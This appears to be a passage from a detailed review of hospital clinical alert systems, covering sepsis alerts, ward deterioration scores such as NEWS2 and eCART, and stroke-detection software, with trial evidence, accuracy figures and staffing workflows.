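The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the finding depends on it. The adjusted result implies one fewer death for every 206 patients screened. About 15% of screened patients triggered an alert, so this is about one death prevented for every 30 patients with an alert. That seems a large effect for the change in treatment the trial recorded. For every 30 patients with an alert, two or three more started new antibiotics than on the wards with hidden alerts, and about two more got intravenous fluids within 12 hours. The alerts may also have led staff to treat other patients sooner or watch them more closely.

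However, emergency resuscitation calls and new dialysis were more common with the alerts, with adjusted odds 24% and 20% higher. These results are hard to reconcile with a 15% lower risk of death, unless the alerts led staff to call for help sooner or the pandemic affected the outcomes differently.

The evidence on antibiotic overuse in SCREEN is mixed. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8% started new antibiotics during their ward stay when staff could see the alert, compared with 72.2% when they could not. *Clostridioides difficile* infections were also more common with visible alerts, at about 6.3 per 1,000 patients compared with 4.8. But new drug-resistant bacteria were slightly less common with visible alerts, and patients spent almost the same number of days without antibiotics in both groups. To know whether the additional prescriptions were unnecessary, researchers would have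 to find out how many of those patients had an infection.

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) reviews only randomized trials available by June 1, 2024, six months before SCREEN's results came out. A randomized trial comparing Epic's version 2 with no alert would be more useful to most American hospitals than another study of its accuracy.

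### Whether better accuracy has made the alerts reviewable

Version 2 roughly halves the number of patients staff need to check for each septic patient it flags. They need to check about four to eight, where the original would have required about seven to 14. At 10 minutes per check, that takes 40 to 80 minutes per case instead of 70 to 140.

A hospital still needs to finish those checks before clinicians would have noticed the sepsis themselves. At Emory, the median correct alert came 84 minutes before clinicians first acted. If seeing the alert and reaching the patient take 15 minutes and the check takes 10, treatment could start about an hour sooner. But a quarter of the correct alerts at Emory came 36 minutes ahead or less, so treatment would start at most 11 minutes sooner. At Oregon, a quarter came no earlier than clinicians' own action. If alerts wait an hour in a queue, as they did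 for the single reviewer in the earlier example, most of the benefit at Emory disappears. Starting treatment an hour sooner matters most in septic shock, and its value for other patients is disputed.

More accurate scores don't necessarily give the clinician more to check. A nurse can check the signs behind a SCREEN alert in a few minutes by counting breaths, repeating the blood pressure and talking to the patient. This confirms the signs but not their cause, since a bleeding ulcer or a clot in the lungs can also produce them, but it gives a doctor somewhere to start. If version 2 flags a patient seven hours before anyone suspects an infection, the examination may be normal, and the nurse has to decide whether the alert is false or early.

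When a patient has a high score but no other signs, the most useful response is probably to take a second set of observations in an hour or two. A hospital could make this standard and call a doctor only when the patient also looks ill or has new organ dysfunction. The TREWS developers also gave up lead time to get more evidence.

### Local validation and drift

A hospital can validate a sepsis model during a silent trial like those described earlier. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study could not run one for version 2 because staff already depended on Epic's alerts. A hospital replacing one version with another could still compare the two in the background before switching.

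The hospital should define sepsis before it looks at the results, and have clinicians read a sample of charts to check whether the definition picks out the right patients, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35 records. It should then measure accuracy using only the scores from before the first culture, antibiotic or lactate order. It should also count the patients who become septic before they have a usable score, since they depend entirely on staff.

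Hospital-wide results can hide differences between departments. At Mass General Brigham, the model's area under the curve for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The best-balanced threshold was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department, and even at 18 the model flagged more than a third of that group. Emergency and ward staff might therefore need different thresholds, or the hospital might turn the alerts off in intensive care, where nurses already watch patients closely.

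Accuracy can also drift after the alerts go live if patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Dutta and colleagues checked the area under the curve every week and found no drift over about five and a half months, but their model ran silently, so doctors could not react to it.

Once doctors can see the alerts, their reactions affect which alerts count as correct. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient without sepsis, that patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the false alert will count as correct. A useful alert may also count as false if early treatment prevents organ failure in a patient with an infection, who then never meets the definition. Wong and colleagues looked for the first problem by comparing the share of patients with sepsis before and after version 2 went live, and found no significant change. This check is sensible, but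 the two effects could cancel out. Reading the charts of some flagged patients would help distinguish the two effects.

A hospital that monitors only the area under the curve could miss a rise in alerts that leaves nurses with far more than they can check. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the original model separated septic from other patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly. Monitoring reports should therefore also include alerts per shift, the PPV, the time to review and what happened to patients whose alerts staff dismissed.

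Small hospitals may have too few sepsis cases to detect drift in an alert's performance. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them, about two a week each. With 50 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a hospital that size could not tell a real decline from chance for many months. Combining its results with those of similar hospitals could give a clearer answer.

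## Deterioration alerts on hospital wards

A deterioration alert warns that a ward patient may soon need intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die, but unlike a sepsis alert, it doesn't give the clinician a specific illness to look for. The cause could be an infection, a hidden bleed, a clot in the lungs or a drug reaction, so whoever answers the alert has to work out whether the patient is getting worse, and then why. Some hospitals make time for this by alerting many hours ahead and employing nurses mainly to check the alerts.

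Most of the events these tools predict are transfers to intensive care. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) examined 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospital campuses in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. Patients deteriorated in 4.6% of these stays. About four in five of those patients were transferred to intensive care, and the rest died on the ward. A transfer depends partly on the staff's judgment and on whether a bed is free. If intensive care is full and a flagged patient recovers on the ward, researchers will count the alert as false, although the same patient might have been transferred on a quieter day and the alert counted as correct.

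### Scoring one patient on NEWS2

Nurses can calculate the British NEWS2 score by hand. They score each of six measurements from 0 to 3, depending on how far it is from normal, and add two points if the patient is receiving oxygen. The table applies the scoring chart from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) to an imaginary patient with a chest infection.

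| | 10 a.m. | Points | 11 a.m. | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 21 | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 96% | 0 |
| Receiving oxygen | No | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 112 | 0 | 106 | 1 |
| Pulse | 95 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.3°C | 1 | 38.3°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5** | | **7** |

Both totals are alert thresholds. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out what staff should do at each level.

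| Score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any one measurement | Every hour | The patient's own medical team reviews |
| 5–6 | Every hour | Urgent assessment by a clinician trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

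The patient in the example moved from an urgent response to an emergency one within an hour, although no single measurement changed much. Starting oxygen added two points, and the improvement in oxygen saturation removed one. The fall in blood pressure added one because the chart's normal range starts at 111. A doctor can see where the seven points came from, so the score is as easy to check as the SCREEN sepsis alerts. However, doctors can learn no more about the cause from the score than from those alerts.

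The group that designed the original NEWS chose its thresholds based on how often each score would trigger an alert and how well it predicted death in the hospital. The Royal College of Physicians explains that an oversensitive system would have overwhelmed hospitals. The College also expects staff to use their judgment. A nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score should still call a senior clinician, and anyone who decides not to act on a high score should record the reason.

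NEWS2 also fixed a predictable source of false alerts. Too much oxygen can harm some people with long-term lung disease, so doctors aim to keep their oxygen saturation at 88–92%. Under the original NEWS, such a patient could score three points for low saturation and two for receiving oxygen, reaching the urgent threshold while being treated correctly. NEWS2 removes the three points by using a separate saturation scale for these patients, but a clinician has to decide who should be scored on it.

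### What the learned scores do differently

Developers of learned scores set the weights by fitting a model to past patients' records. The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) is probably the most widely used. It uses logistic regression to combine 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*).

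AgileMD's eCART uses dozens of inputs and gradient-boosted trees, the same method as the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Two of the most influential inputs are the patient's fastest breathing rate and lowest systolic blood pressure over the previous 24 hours. If a patient was breathing 28 times a minute overnight but 18 times a minute now, NEWS2 gives no points for breathing, while eCART still takes the overnight rate into account. Trends can also prevent false alerts about patients with an unchanged, long-standing abnormality, such as an irregular heartbeat. However, nobody can add up an eCART score at the bedside.

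### Six scores on the same patients

Edelson and colleagues used records from March 2019 to November 2023 to compare eCART, the EDI and a third commercial tool, the Rothman Index, with three simple scores: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older MEWS. To make the comparison fair, they chose a threshold for each tool that gave roughly the same sensitivity as a NEWS score of 5, counting a reading as correct if the patient went to intensive care or died within 24 hours. The resulting sensitivity was 44% for MEWS and 50–52% for the others.

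| | Area under the curve | PPV per reading | Patient stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Stays flagged per deterioration caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 73,761 | 13,989 | 5.3 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 107,208 | 13,719 | 7.8 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 115,301 | 14,055 | 8.2 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 76,287 | 11,805 | 6.5 |
| EDI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 121,471 | 13,685 | 8.9 |
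| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 131,572 | 13,792 | 9.5 |

Using eCART instead of NEWS would have produced alerts in 41,540 fewer patient stays and missed only 66 more deteriorations. Averaged over the whole period, that is about 24 fewer patients to check each day across the seven campuses, or four hours less work a day if each check takes 10 minutes. The EDI performed worse than NEWS, a score nurses can calculate on paper.

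At a higher threshold, matched to a NEWS score of 7, the median lead time from first alert to deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, eight for NEWS and one for the EDI. But the researchers counted every missed deterioration as a lead time of zero, and the EDI missed 46% of them at that threshold, so its median falls just above the missed cases. More than nine in ten of the deteriorations the EDI did catch must have come with at least about an hour's warning, so its main problem was missed deteriorations rather than late alerts.

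Two of the researchers have ties to AgileMD, which sells eCART. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS scores afterward from the records, but the EDI and the Rothman Index ran live, so a correct alert from either could look false if treatment then prevented the deterioration. This is less of a concern because the results were similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts. In two earlier studies at other hospitals, the EDI appeared to do better than NEWS, although those studies defined deterioration differently. Nobody knows how many of the flagged patients the ward staff were already worried about.

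The Yale comparison describes the tools as they ran up to 2023. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) have since reported on the same version of eCART in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, including a test on new patients as their data arrived. The two papers are not independent, because four researchers worked on both.

Other researchers are trying to improve on NEWS2. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that it produces many false positives and ignores age, frailty and laboratory results. The Royal College deliberately left age out because it was not convinced that older patients needed extra points. In *Development and Validation of a NEWS2-Enhanced Multivariable Prediction Model for Clinical Deterioration*, Lo Conte, Fruscoloni and colleagues (2025) build a larger model around NEWS2 rather than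 replace it. This could preserve a score that nurses already know how to check.

### Staged review at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California use a system called Advance Alert Monitor, in which several people check each alert in turn. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward within the next 12 hours. Its developers fitted the model to 649,418 past hospitalizations. The software sends an alert when the risk reaches 8% (Escobar 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). By the earlier reasoning about thresholds, a hospital that acts at 8% accepts between 11 and 12 false alerts for each true one.

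At this threshold, which produces 2.8 daily alerts per 100 patients, the system has a sensitivity of 49%. It therefore misses about half of all deteriorations, and ward staff have to find those patients in the usual way.

Ward staff never see the score. The review has three stages:

1. A specially trained nurse working remotely sees the alert and reads the patient's chart. If the chart supports the alert, the nurse calls the hospital's rapid response nurse.
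2. The rapid response nurse examines the patient, following a set assessment, and contacts the patient's physician.
3. The physician decides on treatment, which can include a move to intensive care, an urgent palliative care consultation or both.

The remote nurse then follows the patient to make sure each step happens. According to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a description by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the physician and record what they did. The agency reports that the nurses consistently met the program's standards more than 90% of the time.

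Each stage reduces the number of alerts the next person has to handle. Suppose 100 alerts include 15 true ones. If the remote nurse dismisses 45 of the 85 false alerts and passes on the rest, the rapid response nurse visits 55 patients instead of 100, and 27% of them are deteriorating instead of 15%. But each stage can also dismiss true alerts. If each of the three people passes on or acts on 95% of the true alerts they receive, 86% of true alerts lead to action. With an alert sensitivity of 49%, the hospital would then act on about 42% of all deteriorations. The remote nurse is the most likely to dismiss a true alert, because they judge the patient from much the same record as the software and cannot go to the bedside.

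### Where the review window comes from

A long prediction period helps only if the hospital can use the hours it provides. Suppose an alert comes at noon for a patient who will collapse at midnight unless treatment begins by 8 p.m. Starting treatment takes an hour, so staff have seven hours for review. Even if the rapid response nurse takes the full three hours, the physician has four hours to repeat blood tests, order a scan or see whether the patient improves. Staff also have time to ask the patient and family whether they want intensive care.

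If the same patient would collapse at 3 p.m. and treatment must begin four hours earlier, the alert has come too late. A hospital using staged review therefore still needs a direct emergency call for patients who are visibly collapsing, like the one NEWS2 requires at a score of 7.

The other requirement is someone who is free to respond. Kaiser provided 4.2 full-time nursing positions per hospital for rapid response, which at 40 hours a week keeps one nurse on duty at all times. These nurses had no regular patients of their own. Over three and a half years, patients at 19 hospitals reached the alert threshold in 43,949 hospitalizations, or fewer than two a day per hospital. At 10 minutes each, first alerts from all 19 hospitals would take the remote nurses less than six hours a day. Repeat alerts and follow-up would add to this, but they had far more time to spare than a ward nurse who has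 to fit alerts around giving medicines and washing patients.

### Whether patients did better

Kaiser turned the system on at the 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar compared two groups of hospitalizations in which a patient reached the alert threshold: 15,487 at hospitals where the system was running and 28,462 at hospitals where it was not. The second group included patients from the year before the first launch. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, hospital, changes over time and other differences, the risk of death within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). AHRQ gives the absolute difference as 3.8 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 26 patients who reached the threshold.

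This is a large effect in a large study, but the study was not a randomized trial. Kaiser drew lots for the order of only the first three hospitals and scheduled the other 16 for practical reasons. Many of the comparison patients also came from earlier years, so the result depends on how well the analysis allowed for other improvements in care. The researchers had planned to measure deaths over 90 days and switched to 30 because Kaiser wanted results sooner. (AHRQ describes the intervention group as the two pilot hospitals, but the main analysis left those hospitals out.)

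#### A huddle at Stanford

Gallo and colleagues studied a much simpler response at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's EDI reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the physician, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below a threshold. A patient whose highest score is 66 is probably about as ill as one whose highest score is 64, but only the first triggers an alert.

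Among 963 patients who scored within seven points of the alert threshold of 65, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points (margin of error 0.8 to 20.1) in the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The researchers found no such drop at the same score before the alerts began or on wards without them, which supports attributing the drop to the alert. They found no clear effect on deaths.

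The fall in rapid response calls could be good or bad. The huddle may have kept patients from getting worse, or it may have brought a doctor to the bedside who then saw no need to call the team. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. At Yale, a threshold of 65 would have caught only 30% of deteriorations.

#### CONCERN and the nurse's own worry

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it, but they can find it hard to justify calling a doctor on that basis (*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*). The CONCERN score is meant to make this worry visible. A worried nurse watches the patient more closely and writes more comments in the record, but other staff rarely read them. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* describes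 how researchers used such patterns to predict deterioration.

The sepsis models looked better than they were because they used information from staff who already suspected sepsis. CONCERN uses this kind of information deliberately. It may give the nurse no lead time, but it can still warn a doctor who has not yet heard that the nurse is worried.

The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes a one-year cluster-randomized trial at two sites, measuring deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions. The results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, showed that patients on units with the CONCERN score had about a third lower risk of death and shorter stays than patients on other units, but about a quarter more unplanned transfers to intensive care. The extra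 transfers may explain why more patients survived, although at Stanford such transfers would have counted against the alert.

Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence than Kaiser's, although a one-third reduction is surprisingly large for displaying a score. Staff also knew which units had the score. The score depends on nurses having time to document their concerns, so on a badly understaffed ward, a sick patient could look safe because the nurse was too busy to take extra measurements.

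#### CHARTWatch

CHARTWatch is a deterioration alert used on the general medicine wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, along with a care pathway for high-risk patients. Charge nurses and bedside nurses also used the risk information to decide how closely to monitor patients and how to assign nurses to them. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the evaluation covered 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after the launch and 8,470 admissions to specialty units without the alerts.

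The specialty units, which did not have the alerts, help show how mortality would have changed without them. Suppose mortality falls from 2.0% to 1.5% on the wards with alerts and from 2.0% to 1.8% on the specialty units. The estimated effect of the alerts is the difference between the two falls, or 0.3 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of only the wards with alerts would give an estimate of 0.5 points. In the actual results, published in 2024, deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell by about a quarter on the general medicine wards and by less on the specialty units.

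The method assumes that both groups of wards would have changed in the same way without the alerts. That is doubtful here because the study period included the pandemic, which may have affected general medicine and specialty patients differently. The study also covered only one hospital, and with so few deaths, chance could account for much of the difference.

#### When the response defines the groups

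*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) uses a weaker design. Among 2,906 ward patients with an alert, it compares the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients with a response (about 15) and 2.07% of the others (about 31).

This comparison has the same problem as the TREWS one, because busy staff may respond less and also give worse care. Timing could also bias it, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would be counted in the group without a response. If that happened to eight of the 31, leaving them out would cut that group's rate to about 1.5% and remove roughly half the difference.

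### Model, staff or protocol

None of these studies shows how much the prediction contributed. Kaiser introduced the software, the dedicated nurses and the three-hour response together. The rapid response nurses also made rounds of high-risk patients when they were not answering alerts. Nurses who are free to visit sick patients day and night might save lives with a much cruder list of patients, or without a list.

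There is some evidence that the response to an alert matters more than the model that generates it. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital where a monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid response team. The system did not need a learned score. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, though other changes may have contributed because this was a before-and-after study. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one trial randomizing individual patients to an early warning score. In that trial, the score made no significant difference to transfers to intensive care.

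To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare wards that differ in only one way. The death rates in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Deaths per 100 high-risk patients |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 20 |
| Extra nurses, who choose whom to visit | 18 |
| Extra nurses, alerted by NEWS2 | 17.5 |
| Extra nurses, alerted by a learned score | 17 |

In this example, the nurses account for two of the three deaths prevented, having any alert accounts for half a death, and having the better model accounts for the other half. A study with only the top and bottom rows would show only the program's total effect, and a hospital might then buy the software and leave out the nurses. A study could test the protocol by comparing wards with the same nurses and alerts, where some follow a fixed procedure with a time limit and others decide for themselves how to respond.

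To detect the difference between 17.5% and 17%, such a trial would need roughly 90,000 high-risk patients in each group, twice as many as reached the threshold in the whole Kaiser study. A hospital system could more easily keep its nurses and randomly assign wards to NEWS2 or a learned score, with the thresholds set to give the same number of alerts. It could then count how many deteriorating patients the nurses reached before ward staff called for help. This would show whether the better model lets the same nurses reach more patients in time to help them, though it would not measure lives saved.

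## Stroke alerts from brain scans

A stroke alert flags one specific problem, a blocked artery in the brain, which a specialist can often check for in a minute or two by opening the scan the software analyzed. Hospitals use the software mainly to get a specialist to look at the scan sooner.

### From the scanner to the specialist

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage, usually a clot, in one of the main arteries that supply the brain. It accounts for about 30% of strokes caused by blocked arteries, according to *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*. Thrombectomy, which pulls the clot out, reduces disability in about one of every 2.6 patients treated, according to *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions*.

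An ordinary CT scan shows bleeding well but often doesn't show the clot. To find it, staff perform CT angiography, which means injecting a dye into a vein and scanning the head and neck as the dye fills the arteries. A blocked artery seems to stop short. The software then works in parallel with the hospital's normal routine:

1. The scanner automatically sends the images to the software, often on a remote server.
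2. The software decides whether a large artery is blocked. At four Houston hospitals, sending and analyzing the images took less than five minutes on average.
3. If it detects a blockage, it sends an alert to the stroke team's phones.
4. A specialist opens the images, on the phone or at a workstation, and decides whether the clot is real.

The team still has to decide whether to perform a thrombectomy. That depends on how disabled the patient is, when the symptoms began and how much brain tissue doctors can still save, so a correct alert doesn't always lead to the procedure.

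### The triage-and-notification class

The FDA regulates most of this software as "radiological computer aided triage and notification software" under 21 CFR 892.2080. The agency created the class on February 13, 2018, according to the order that added it to the regulations (FDA, 2020). The first product was Viz.ai's ContaCT, as RAPS's *FDA classifies three radiology devices* reports.

Under the rule, published in the eCFR, such software notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent scan is ready for review. It does not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. It runs in parallel with the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases," so a radiologist still has to read every scan, whether or not the software sends an alert.

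The software does not point to the clot, so the specialist has to find it. This takes slightly longer than checking a marked spot, but it makes the review more independent. A separate FDA class covers software that locates and describes abnormalities, and makers of that software have to show that doctors read scans better with it than without it. Makers of triage software have to report its accuracy and show that it triages effectively, for example by getting clinicians to review urgent scans sooner. The rule doesn't require them to show that doctors make fewer mistakes.

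### Accuracy in consecutive patients

To estimate how many alerts will be correct, researchers need to test the software on every eligible patient who arrives. Soun, Zolyan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, did this with a product called RAPID LVO at the stroke center of the University of California, Irvine (UC Irvine). Of 321 consecutive patients with suspected stroke, 47 had a large vessel occlusion. The reported percentages imply these counts:

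| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Large vessel occlusion | 45 | 2 |
| No large vessel occlusion | 40 | 234 |

The sensitivity was 96% and the specificity 85%. The PPV was 53%, so a specialist who opened a flagged scan had about an even chance of finding a clot. For Epic's current sepsis model, the PPV per encounter was only 13% to 26%.

Most of the false alerts at UC Irvine came from arteries that changed width, for example because disease had narrowed them. Soun and colleagues note that such narrowing is more common in people of Asian and Pacific Islander descent, who made up over a third of their patients. A hospital with different patients might get fewer false alerts.

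The PPV also depends on what share of the scanned patients have an occlusion. *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package* tested JLK-LVO on 796 patients and found a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 90.4%. All the patients had a confirmed stroke from a blocked artery, and 24% had a large vessel occlusion. At that rate, the PPV is about 75%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 62% at UC Irvine, where 15% of patients had an occlusion, and about 33% in a hospital where 5% did.

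Results also vary between products and between studies of the same product. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of four products, gives typical sensitivities of 78% to 97% and specificities of 74% to 97% for the largest arteries. Vendors initiated some of the research behind these figures. The review also describes a 50-patient comparison in which Aidoc's software found 78% of occlusions and RapidAI's found 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

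Aidoc (2026) reports better results from a conference presentation by the University of Texas Medical Branch. In 1,557 consecutive scans, Aidoc's software had a sensitivity of 92.6% for the largest arteries, compared with 70.4% for an unnamed competitor. A company's press release about its own product is weak evidence for choosing that product, but the gap is a good reason for hospitals to test any product on their own scans.

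### The clots that software misses most often

Most of these tools are best at detecting clots in the internal carotid artery, which carries blood up through the neck into the skull, and in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, called M1. They do worse on M2, the next segment, where the artery has divided into smaller branches. *Use of artificial intelligence in the management of stroke* cites a pooled analysis in which sensitivity for M2 clots was only 64% and specificity was 97%.

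Detection also depends on where in the carotid artery the clot is. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* reports that software found 84% to 100% of clots at the top of the artery, where it divides. One included study, by Mellander and colleagues, reported very low sensitivity for clots that leave this division open. The same study found zero sensitivity for the arteries at the back of the brain, with a margin of error reaching 20%. Newer software may do better. Aidoc reports 79.2% sensitivity for these arteries in a test on 1,000 scans at Saint Louis University.

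A high headline sensitivity can exclude such clots. RAPID LVO did not have FDA authorization to detect M2 clots or clots at the back of the brain, so Soun and colleagues counted the software as correct when it did not flag them. Doctors do treat many patients with these clots. At least 70 (29%) of 243 thrombectomy patients at the four Houston hospitals had clots in M2 or in the arteries at the back of the brain. Software that caught 96% of the other patients' clots and none of these 70 would flag no more than about 68% of the treated patients.

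### What a wrong alert costs

A specialist needs a few minutes to open the scan and dismiss a false alert. UC Irvine had 85 alerts over about half a year, or roughly three a week. If each false alert took five minutes, all 40 false alerts would have taken less than three and a half hours. The consequences are more serious if a small hospital calls an ambulance and sends the patient to another city before anyone checks the scan. Frequent false alerts could also lead to alert fatigue, though three alerts a week is far fewer than ward nurses receive.

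A missed occlusion can do much more harm than a false alert, because a patient whose team waits for the radiologist's report loses the time an alert would have saved. Based on the estimate from Saver and colleagues described earlier, a 15-minute delay would leave about 39 of every 1,000 successfully treated patients more disabled, or one in 26. At the accuracy measured at UC Irvine, finding 26 occlusions would produce about 23 false alerts, which would take specialists just under two hours at five minutes each. If each correct alert saved 15 minutes, one of the 26 patients would avoid some disability. That is a very good use of specialists' time, but only if the alerts actually speed up treatment.

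When software misses a clot, radiologists still read the scan as usual, so the patient should be no worse off than in a hospital without the software. But radiologists may read flagged scans first, which delays the missed one. Doctors may also take the lack of an alert as a sign that the arteries are clear, which is the error of omission described earlier as part of automation bias.

In Soun and colleagues' study, residents finished their reports on scans without a large vessel occlusion in an average of 22 minutes after the software arrived, down from 32. The researchers suggest that less experienced readers may have relied on the tool more, which could explain why residents sped up and senior radiologists did not. This gives some reason to worry that the lack of an alert reassured residents, though they may have worked faster for other reasons. The study did not test whether they missed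 more.

### Why vendors usually fix the threshold

Hospitals can choose the alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model, but vendors usually set the threshold for stroke software. This is partly because the FDA's rule requires vendors to test their software and describe its accuracy on the label. Those figures apply only at the threshold the vendor tested, so a hospital that lowered the threshold to catch more clots would be using a tool whose accuracy nobody had measured.

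Moving the threshold may also make less difference than it does for sepsis. JLK-LVO gives each scan a score from 0 to 100, and few patients scored between 20 and 60, so a hospital could move the threshold from 30 to 50 and hardly change the number of alerts. The researchers sorted the scores into four bands, from "unlikely" to "suggestive," which would let a specialist see that a score of 65 is much less certain than one of 95.

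If the threshold is fixed, a hospital that gets too many false alerts can still change who receives them. It could send each alert to one on-call neurologist, who would call the rest of the team after seeing the scan. This protects the others from interruptions but delays everyone if the neurologist is busy with another patient.

### The Houston trial

The best evidence that these alerts speed up treatment comes from a randomized trial at the four Houston hospitals between January 2021 and February 2022. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which used a stepped-wedge design like the SCREEN sepsis trial's. All four hospitals sent scans to Viz.ai's software from the start, but staff saw no alerts until their hospital's turn. The order was random, except that the main academic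 hospital went last because it needed more time to prepare its many trainees.

The trial included 243 patients who came through the emergency department and had thrombectomy, 140 before the alerts and 103 after. The first two columns of the table give medians or percentages, and the third is adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity.

| | Before alerts | With alerts | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
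| Hospital door to groin puncture | 100 min | 88 min | 11.2 min faster |
| Start of CT to start of thrombectomy | 85 min | 72 min | 9.8 min faster |
| Hospital door to clot-dissolving drug | 30 min | 28 min | No clear difference |
| Length of stay | 7 days | 6 days | No clear difference |

The margin of error for the main result ran from 4.2 to 18.2 minutes. When the researchers allowed for gradual improvement over the trial, the estimate barely changed, but the margin widened to between half a minute and 22 minutes. Eleven minutes can matter a lot when a patient arrives late. The patient in the earlier example, who reached the hospital at 1:30 p.m., had eight minutes left for review, and the faster pace would raise that to 19.

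The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the alerts could live independently, compared with 32% of those treated without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, which is far too large a drop for 11 minutes to explain. The researchers mention that the later group had fewer carotid clots and fewer serious bleeds, though neither difference was statistically significant.

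Because the trial included only patients who had thrombectomy, it also provides no data on false alerts or on patients who went untreated because nobody found the clot in time.

#### Detection or messaging

When a hospital's turn came, staff got the alerts, a way to view scans on their phones and a group chat about each patient all at once, so the trial can't separate their effects. A neurologist who already suspected a clot could have used the chat to call in the anesthetist and the procedure room staff together instead of phoning them one by one. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see how long each step took.

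Ebirim, Le and Samaha (2026), in *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms*, studied how staff used the app for 101 of the trial's patients. Each additional comment per patient was associated with a groin puncture 2.6 minutes sooner (margin of error 0.1 to 5.1 minutes). The number of people using the app made no clear difference.

This fits the idea that communication produced much of the benefit, but the evidence is weak. Nobody assigned staff to write more comments, so a well-organized team may both write more and work faster. Ebirim and colleagues disclose that the senior researcher has received consulting fees from Viz.ai for unrelated work. A trial could settle the question by giving every hospital the chat and image viewer first, then switching on the alerts at one hospital after another in random order.

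### When faster reports do not speed up treatment

At UC Irvine, the software sped up radiology reports but not treatment. Soun and colleagues compared 439 patients who came before its introduction with 321 who came after. The average time to a report fell from 31 minutes to 22. For residents reading scans that showed an occlusion, it fell from 31 minutes to seven. But the median time from arrival to groin puncture was 97 minutes before and 101 minutes after, which is not a meaningful difference.

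The stroke team there goes with the patient to the scanner and often reads the images before the alert arrives, so a faster report cannot speed up the decisions the team makes without it. Patients treated after the software was introduced also had somewhat worse symptoms at discharge, adjusting for other differences. Those months included the hospital's worst period of COVID-19 admissions, and only 105 patients in the two groups received treatment, so this is not good evidence that the software did harm.

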